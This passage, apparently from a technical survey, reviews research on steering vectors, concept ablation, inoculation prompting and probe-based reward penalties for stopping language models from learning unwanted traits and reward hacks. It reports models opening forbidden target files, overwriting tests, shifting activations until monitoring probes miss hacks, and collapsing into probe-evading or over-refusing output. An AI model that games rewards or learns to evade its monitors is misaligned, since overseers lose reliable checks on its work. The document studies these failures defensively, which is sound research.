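Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, keeps the edit on during the update. It projects chosen directions out of the activations in both the forward and backward passes, so the model has to fit the data without them. Nadaf used the same kind of intervention in the persona experiment.

With the hook removed, a model trained with CAFT should show the trait near its level before fine-tuning, unless the model has rebuilt it elsewhere, because a projection leaves no fixed amount for the weights to cancel. Preventative steering, by contrast, can push the trait below that level.

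An ablation can also remove a bad trait by preventing learning altogether, as may have happened in Nadaf's experiment. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used training data that paired an unwanted trait with an unrelated wanted one. In one dataset, the answers recommended dangerous extreme sports in French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

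Across nine such setups and five model families, CAFT had a worse average trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. The confidence intervals were wide, and the methods' ranking varied between setups. In three setups where a prompt couldn't reliably produce the unwanted trait, preventative steering worked in two, and CAFT did slightly better than prompting.

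Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the steering vector with an adapter. They train this adapter to show the unwanted trait, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the task. They then discard the first adapter. This method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering on average, but it also kept less of the wanted trait. A frozen adapter with random weights made almost no difference, so the suppression depended on the adapter supplying the unwanted trait.

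### Side effects on refusal

Researchers had mostly checked preventative steering for its effect on the trait and on general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also tested whether it changed how often models comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on hallucination data and on sycophancy data, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, showed large changes when they steered with the hallucination vector:

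| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals much more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusals occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by at most 2.1 points within any sweep, so a developer who checked only capability and the target trait would have missed the shift in refusals.

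The side effect was welcome here, and it may have partly reversed damage from the hallucination data. Without steering, models fine-tuned on that data complied with harmful requests far more often than models fine-tuned on the sycophancy data (61% against 8% for Llama), so the hallucination data had probably made the models less likely to refuse.

Steering with the sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance on the unsafe prompts in a second benchmark, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, HarmBench compliance began and ended at 48%, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes could be noise. The large drops with the hallucination vector appeared in all three models.

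### Steering during preference training

Preference training is closer to RL, though it also uses fixed text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Fel and colleagues used it to train OLMo-3-7B on a public dataset that makes the model more sycophantic, meaning it more often abandons an answer when a user objects. A judge model flagged fewer than 1% of the responses as sycophantic, so there was no obvious set of bad examples to remove.

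Preventative steering kept more of the benefit of DPO at a given level of sycophancy than most alternatives did. Filtering the data, changing the reward and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need visible examples of the trait, while a steering vector changes the direction of the gradient on every example. However, they rated preventative steering's results as moderate, and a penalty on the model's reliance on the sycophancy direction did better.

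When training uses pairs of responses, the developer also has to choose which one to steer. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, wanted a model to refuse more harmful requests, but in some of their training pairs the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. They first tried to amplify refusal by steering the preferred responses. This worked poorly, and afterwards the refusal vector had less influence on the model. Recomputing the vector after training recovered only part of the effect, which suggests that the model had learned to bypass the edit.

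They then added the refusal vector to the rejected responses instead. The vector accounted for the refusals in that text, so DPO put less pressure on the model to avoid refusing. This worked better and left the refusal direction more usable. The two attempts shared a goal and a concept but gave different results, so researchers have to choose a hook's sign and its place in the loss together.

### Injecting a vector to make given answers more likely

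Chen and colleagues used their update-only hook in supervised training to help models learn from answers they would not have written. Before training, the model writes its own answer to each question. The researchers average the activations over that answer and over the reference answer, then subtract the first average from the second. During fine-tuning, they use the difference to move the activations at each answer token towards those of the reference.

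Their best version uses a separate vector for each question and rotates the activation a tenth of the way towards it, which preserves its length. Average accuracy over three runs, with the vector off at test time, was:

| Training setup | Ordinary training | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, 1.5B model | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics, 7B model | 77.7% | 80.7% |
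| Competition mathematics, 4B model | 42.5% | 47.1% |
| Competition mathematics, 1.5B model, answers from a reasoning model | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Programming, 1.5B model | 46.1% | 46.5% |

The gain was largest when the reference answers were long reasoning traces from another model, which the smaller model would rarely produce. Adding the vector to the untrained model also made those answers clearly more likely, so the hook reduced the mismatch. The vector had little effect when the reference answers came from models that didn't use extended reasoning. Random vectors lowered the 1.5B model's grade-school accuracy from 59.1% to 54.8%, so the gain there didn't come from noise alone.

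These gains seem to conflict with preventative steering. If weights don't learn what a vector supplies, removing a vector that points towards correct answers should make the model worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector mostly supplies the style and format of the reference answers, so the gradient mainly trains the reasoning. Two of their measurements support this. Training with the vector changed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to it, whereas ordinary training moved them partly along it. Turning the vector back on at test time also lowered accuracy, even though the model had been trained with it on.

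The method therefore depends on the vector carrying the part of the answer that the developer doesn't need the model to learn. That may be why it didn't help with programming, where Chen and colleagues found that the reference direction conflicted with the direction of programs that passed the tests. The hook also can't simply be moved to RL rollouts, because it requires a reference answer for each question.

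### The same choice with prompts

An instruction can also be present in one phase and absent in the other, and there is some evidence on this from RL. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards. On Grant and colleagues' evil data, sampling from three such prompts protected the model about as well as steering at strength 2 (31.6 against 33.3), but it barely reduced a trait the model already had. Riché and colleagues cite production RL runs by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting cut the broader misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%. They also warn that if the instruction is present during sampling, it can push exploration towards the unwanted strategy. Recontextualization, from Azarbal and colleagues, avoids this by sampling with an instruction that discourages misbehaviour and updating as though the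 instruction had allowed it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this can reduce specification gaming, in which a model meets the letter of its objective but not the intent. A separate case study found that removing explanatory context increased reward hacking. In the *VSPO* comparison, an instruction present only during sampling did little to teach expert style. Prompts also have side effects. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites an experiment in which inoculating against playfulness also held back empathy, and Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt telling the model not to be malicious could bring the suppressed trait back.

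## Penalising the representation instead

A representation penalty changes the reward, rather than using a hook to change what the model samples. The policy generates every rollout without intervention, a probe or concept direction converts its activations into a score, and the trainer subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward. Because the sampling is unchanged, the data stay on-policy apart from engine noise.

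In the toy example, a hack pays 0.8 more than an honest attempt. If a penalty takes λ off every hack, the update with a mean baseline is

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − λ)

Without a penalty, this is 0.20, as before. It falls to zero at λ = 0.8 and to −0.05 at λ = 1, where hacking declines. Unlike a sampling hook with a mean baseline, a penalty can reverse the update, because hacks still appear in the data at their natural rate and now receive less reward than honest work.

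Scoring the activations takes little compute. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored code written by Qwen3-8B using the activations the model had already computed while writing it. The monitor, which also used some simple features of the finished files, took 8 milliseconds and required no further tokens from the language model.

### Two ways to lower a score

Write C(y) for the penalty on a response y, computed with the current weights. The expected penalty is the sum of π(y)C(y) over all responses. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

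∇E_π[C] = E_π[ C ∇log π ] + E_π[ ∇C ]

Fel and colleagues derive the same split for penalties summed over tokens. Training moves the weights against the penalty's gradient, so the ∇log π term makes high-scoring responses less likely, and the ∇C term changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. The ∇C term exists only if the trainer backpropagates through the probe into the layers below it. If the trainer treats the score as a plain number, like the result of a unit test, only the ∇log π term remains.

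To see what the extra term can do, suppose a hack's score is φ, a trainable number that starts at 1, and an honest attempt always scores 0. With λ = 1, the update to the hack's logit is 0.25 × (0.8 − φ), or −0.05 at the start. The update to φ is −0.5, ten times as large. Once φ falls below 0.8, the update to the logit turns positive and the model learns to hack more, even with the penalty still in place. In a real model the score isn't a free parameter, and lowering it may disturb activations that the task needs, so evasion won't always be this quick.

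Even with the gradient through the score blocked, the score can drift because the probe runs on the activations of the policy being trained, and every update changes them. Hacks with the lowest scores keep the most reward, so training reinforces them along with whatever in the weights produced them. A developer can rule out this drift by running the probe on a frozen model's activations over the finished text, since the policy can then lower its score only by writing something different.

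### The Countdown experiment

Fel and colleagues tested such penalties on Qwen3.5-9B with a version of Countdown. The model reads the starting numbers from a file and submits arithmetic expressions, but the prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. A second file holds the exact target, and the prompt forbids the model to open it. The reward is 0.8 + 0.2/n for a correct expression on attempt n and 0 for failure.

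The target is always the lowest number in the interval. The prompt doesn't mention this, but a model can discover it by trial and error and then earn the full reward without opening the forbidden file. Honest success is therefore much easier to learn here than in the programming environments, where the model has to write a correct program.

Each rollout's score s was the highest projection of any token's layer-19 activation onto a concept direction, standardised within its group of 32. The reward became

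r′ = r − λ_g s, where λ_g = 0.4 × min(1, group's reward spread / initial reward spread)

and the spread is a standard deviation. Suppose that all rollouts that peek at the file have one score and all others a lower one. If a fraction f of the group peeks, the two scores differ by 1/√(f(1 − f)), which is at least 2. At full strength, peeking therefore costs at least 0.8 compared with an honest solution. It even leaves a successful peek worse off than a failure when f is below 20%. The model peeked in about 15% of rollouts at the start, so the penalty was probably strong enough to make peeking the worst option from the first update.

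Unlike Advantage Modification, the Countdown penalty also gives a bonus to rollouts that score below the group mean, which keeps rare honest rollouts well ahead of the rest. The penalty vanishes when all rewards in a group are equal, so it could not correct a model that already peeks successfully every time.

Ordinary GRPO raised the peeking rate from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. Every variant that penalised a meaningful direction nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and the models solved 96–98% of puzzles honestly by the end. These figures are averages over three runs.

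The change also carried over to chess puzzles on which the models hadn't trained, again with the solution in a forbidden file:

| Model | Opened the forbidden file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the policy's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model's activations | At most 0.4% | 71% |

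No hook or penalty was active during the chess test, so the weights themselves had changed.

### Removing hacks from the data is not enough

Fel and colleagues ran one comparison arm that bears directly on sampling hooks. Before computing advantages, they discarded every rollout in which the model peeked, and the model stayed honest in only one of three runs. Discarding does what an ideal suppressing hook would do, since it keeps the bad behaviour out of the update and leaves only text sampled from the clean policy.

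Wong and colleagues saw something similar in their programming environment. They used perfect labels to discard every hack, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They had labelled a rollout a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed the real ones. Rollouts that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data with full reward, which taught the model to overwrite tests.

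Jiang and colleagues recommend labelling attempts at a shortcut, whether or not they succeed, and found that this substantially improved detection. A sampling hook should also target attempts, because if it suppresses only complete hacks, training on the rollouts can still reinforce the behaviour that leads to them.

### What happens to the probe

Low peeking doesn't guarantee that the probe still works. Fel and colleagues took held-out text written by the original Countdown model and ran it through later checkpoints. Because the text stayed the same, any loss of accuracy had to come from changed activations. The original probe started at 98% balanced accuracy, where 50% would be chance. After 150 updates the results were:

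| Penalty | Original probe | Newly fitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients flow through the score | 57% | 97–98% |
| No gradients through the score | 87–90% | 97–98% |

In both cases, a new linear probe could still find a direction that carried the information. But the old probe lost 8 to 11 points even without gradients through the score.

Fel and colleagues isolated the effect of those gradients in a further experiment. They trained two chat models to give fewer harmful answers, using a loss computed on a frozen copy, so that its gradient reached the policy only through token probabilities. When they then added a penalty that backpropagated through the policy's own activations, the original probe's AUC fell from 82 to 67 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 84 to 74 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each result comes from a single run.

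In long runs, freezing the scorer protected the probe, but the model could still learn to write useless text that scored well. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the original probe still had an AUC of about 85. By then, answers to harmful prompts had turned into moralising monologues or strings of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts in XSTest, respectively.

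### When a probe penalty fails

Wong and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with Qwen3-4B. Their main probe was trained on general examples of deception, none of which involved overwriting tests. The penalty for a flagged rollout was 3 points, the same size as the reward for a correct solution. Over ten seeds, most runs still ended in hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the model had before training.

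The models first adopted hacks that the probe had missed from the start. The activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant, and the same text then scored lower on the probe. Scores fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.37. No gradient passed through the probe, so the reward alone was enough to cause the shift.

The shift was strongest at layer 22, where the probe read the activations. It was smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, and layers after 22 shifted slightly the other way. Probes at other layers might therefore have kept working. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs, where gradients did flow through a layer-19 probe, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

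The type of probe doesn't explain the failure. According to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Gupta and Jenner found that models could evade standard linear probes during RL, but not probes that use attention or take a maximum over tokens. Wong and colleagues' probe failed even though it did both.

### When hacking still pays

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the penalty makes hacking less profitable than honest work. Let R be the share of hacks that the probe flags, F the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, p the share of honest attempts that succeed, and w the size of the penalty relative to the reward for a correct solution. Leaving out the reward for code that compiles, which both receive, a hack earns 1 − wR on average and an honest attempt earns p − wF. Honest work pays more only if

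w(R − F) > 1 − p

Wong and colleagues put the honest success rate at about 35% when hacking breaks out. With their standard penalty, w = 1, so R − F has to exceed 0.65. The rates they measured before training give:

| Probe | R | F | R − F | Average gain from hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General deception data | 51% | 10% | 0.41 | +0.24 |
| Same probe, lower threshold | 88% | 40% | 0.48 | +0.17 |
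| Hacks from the same environment | 92% | 6% | 0.87 | −0.22 |

The 6% follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall. With the general probe, hacking earned more reward than honest work even before the model had learned any evasion, which fits the order of events in the runs. With the probe trained on hacks from the same environment, honest work earned more, and that probe did suppress hacking.

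The inequality leaves out GRPO's comparison within groups and treats R as fixed, though in practice R can fall. In another of Wong and colleagues' environments, where the model wrote biographies and hacked by inventing facts, the probe caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during RL. They also simulated monitors with random errors, which a model can't learn to exploit. With 70% accuracy, such a monitor has an R − F of 0.40, about the same as the general probe, yet it suppressed hacking at least as well. The pattern of a probe's errors therefore matters as well as their number.

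### Why Countdown went better

Given the inequality, the environment is the most likely reason for the better results on Countdown. Once the model has learned that the target is the lowest number in the interval, p is close to 1, and even a weak penalty outweighs the gain from peeking. On the programming problems, the success rate started at about 20%. When Wong and colleagues used an easier set with a starting rate of 49%, hacking developed in 60% of runs without a monitor, compared with 100% on the hard set.

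Probe data also matter. For Countdown, one direction came from the original model's own tool calls in that environment. Wong and colleagues' successful probe came from hacks in three of their unmonitored runs. When they repeated those three runs with the penalty, none ended in hacking and the activations didn't shift. With seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted by −0.32, more than with the general probe. The penalty can therefore suppress hacking even when the representation shifts.

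Preliminary results that Wong and colleagues published in December 2025 fit this pattern. In an earlier version of the programming environment, a probe penalty reduced hacking to 0%. That probe had also been trained on hacks of the same kind, and the comparison covered three seeds and 200 steps. The later work, with ten seeds and 400 steps, qualifies this result by showing that it depended on having examples of the hack in advance.

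Jiang and colleagues also had many examples in advance, with 133,009 labelled training rollouts from the model they monitored. Strong penalties cut the share of test-passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor stayed accurate as the policy changed. But their prompts encouraged shortcuts, and one told the model to make the program print a success message by any means. With a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 rollouts, so these runs are stronger evidence that a penalty can counteract an instruction to cheat than that it can stop a hack from emerging.

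Familiar examples can't be the whole explanation, because Fel and colleagues report that all their penalised variants worked, including one that used a mean-difference direction built from synthetic solutions to ordinary software tasks.

The scaling of the penalty may explain why the Countdown probe survived better. Once nearly every rollout in a group solves the puzzle on an early attempt, the rewards are almost equal, so λ_g shrinks towards zero and the penalty nearly disappears. By contrast, the penalty on flagged programs stays at 3 points for as long as the probe keeps flagging them.

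Such continued pressure can make a probe miss real hacks. In one programming run, Wong and colleagues lowered the probe's threshold so far that it flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start. The model never learned to hack, so every flag was a false alarm. By step 400 the flags had nearly stopped, and the activations had shifted by −0.2. The probe then caught only 48% of real hacks from other runs, down from 89%. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate would have called this run a success, even though the probe would have missed about half of any later hacks.

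With a larger penalty (w = 2), even the general probe satisfies the inequality at a 35% success rate. Wong and colleagues did find less hacking when the penalty made up more of the total reward, but the activations also shifted more. When they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing useless programs that the probe didn't flag.

Three successful seeds are limited evidence that a method is reliable, because a method that fails in one run out of five would still succeed in all three about half the time. The three ways of computing the Countdown score give at least nine successful runs in total, which is better evidence, but all of them used the same environment and model.

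### Penalties on steered rollouts

A developer might combine the methods, for example by steering the rollouts and penalising a hacking score. If the hook ablates a direction, a score read along that direction right after the hook is zero for every rollout, so the trainer would have to compute the score by running the finished text through the model with the hook off. But the hook has also changed the text, and the score may reflect that change instead of the hack.

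An experiment on a scaled-down copy of the programming environment shows how easily this can happen. An independent researcher used a concept vector to decide which updates should go into a removable adapter, as in the gradient-routing method described earlier. To make hacking emerge sooner, the researcher added four hacks from another source to each batch of about 32 rollouts for the first 30 steps. All the honest solutions came from the model in training. After training, with the adapter removed, the hacking rates were:

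| Vector that sorted the updates | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| No routing | 32% |
| Random direction | 9% |
| Hacks minus honest solutions | 0% |
| Vampires minus werewolves | 0% |

Almost any meaningful direction could separate the borrowed text from the model's own, and in these batches the borrowed text was always a hack. This would explain how the vampire vector worked, since it can't have detected cheating.

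The vectors did much worse when the model generated all of the text itself. The researcher rated them with an F-score that weights precision more heavily than recall and has a maximum of 1. In the residual stream, vectors built from contrasting pairs scored 0.33 to 0.37, and the vampire vector scored 0.26. Elsewhere in the model, the best vector that used no labelled rollouts scored 0.45. A residual-stream direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69.

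These scores could be consistent with the AUC of 97 that Wu and Tang reported for their shortcut direction, because the models, training examples and measures all differ. Suppose that 2% of rollouts are hacks and a classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Its AUC could be about 98, yet only 27% of its flags would be correct and its F-score would be 0.31. Such a classifier would be too imprecise for routing, which depends on confident labels. A reward penalty could still work with it, since R − F is 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05), but most of the penalised rollouts would not be hacks.

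With steered rollouts, the risk is greatest when a group mixes hooked and unhooked samples, as in the exploration methods. Standardising the scores within the group could then reward or penalise the steering itself. The developer can check for this by comparing the scores of honest rollouts sampled with the hook on and off. They should also score the rollouts with a direction for an unrelated concept. If that direction separates the supposed hacks as well as the hacking direction does, the score is measuring something other than hacking.

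The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Off-policy mismatch | Pressure to compensate | What persists at deployment | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook during sampling only | Present. Exact correction cancels the suppression of hacking. | Indirect. Updates favour hacks that the hook doesn't block. | Only what the updates wrote into the weights. The hook's own suppression ends when it comes off. | Weak for reward hacking, with two small models and no reported spread between runs. Better for exploration. |
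| Hook during sampling and update | None in training, but the deployed policy differs if the hook comes off. | Direct. The weights can rebuild an ablated concept elsewhere. | The old encoding returns after ablation, unless the hook stays on for good. | No direct RL test. The nearest evidence is from supervised fine-tuning and preference training. |
| Penalty through the reward | None from the penalty. | Moderate. Low-scoring hacks keep more reward, and activations can drift. | The learned behaviour, without a hook. The original probe may be less accurate. | Strongest for reward hacking, with several environments and up to ten seeds, but results depend on the probe and the task. |
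| Penalty with gradients through the score | None from the penalty. | Strong. Training can lower the score of unchanged text. | The learned behaviour, without a hook. The original probe may fail, though a new one can work. | Limited to two kinds of task, with three seeds on Countdown and one per setting on harmfulness. |
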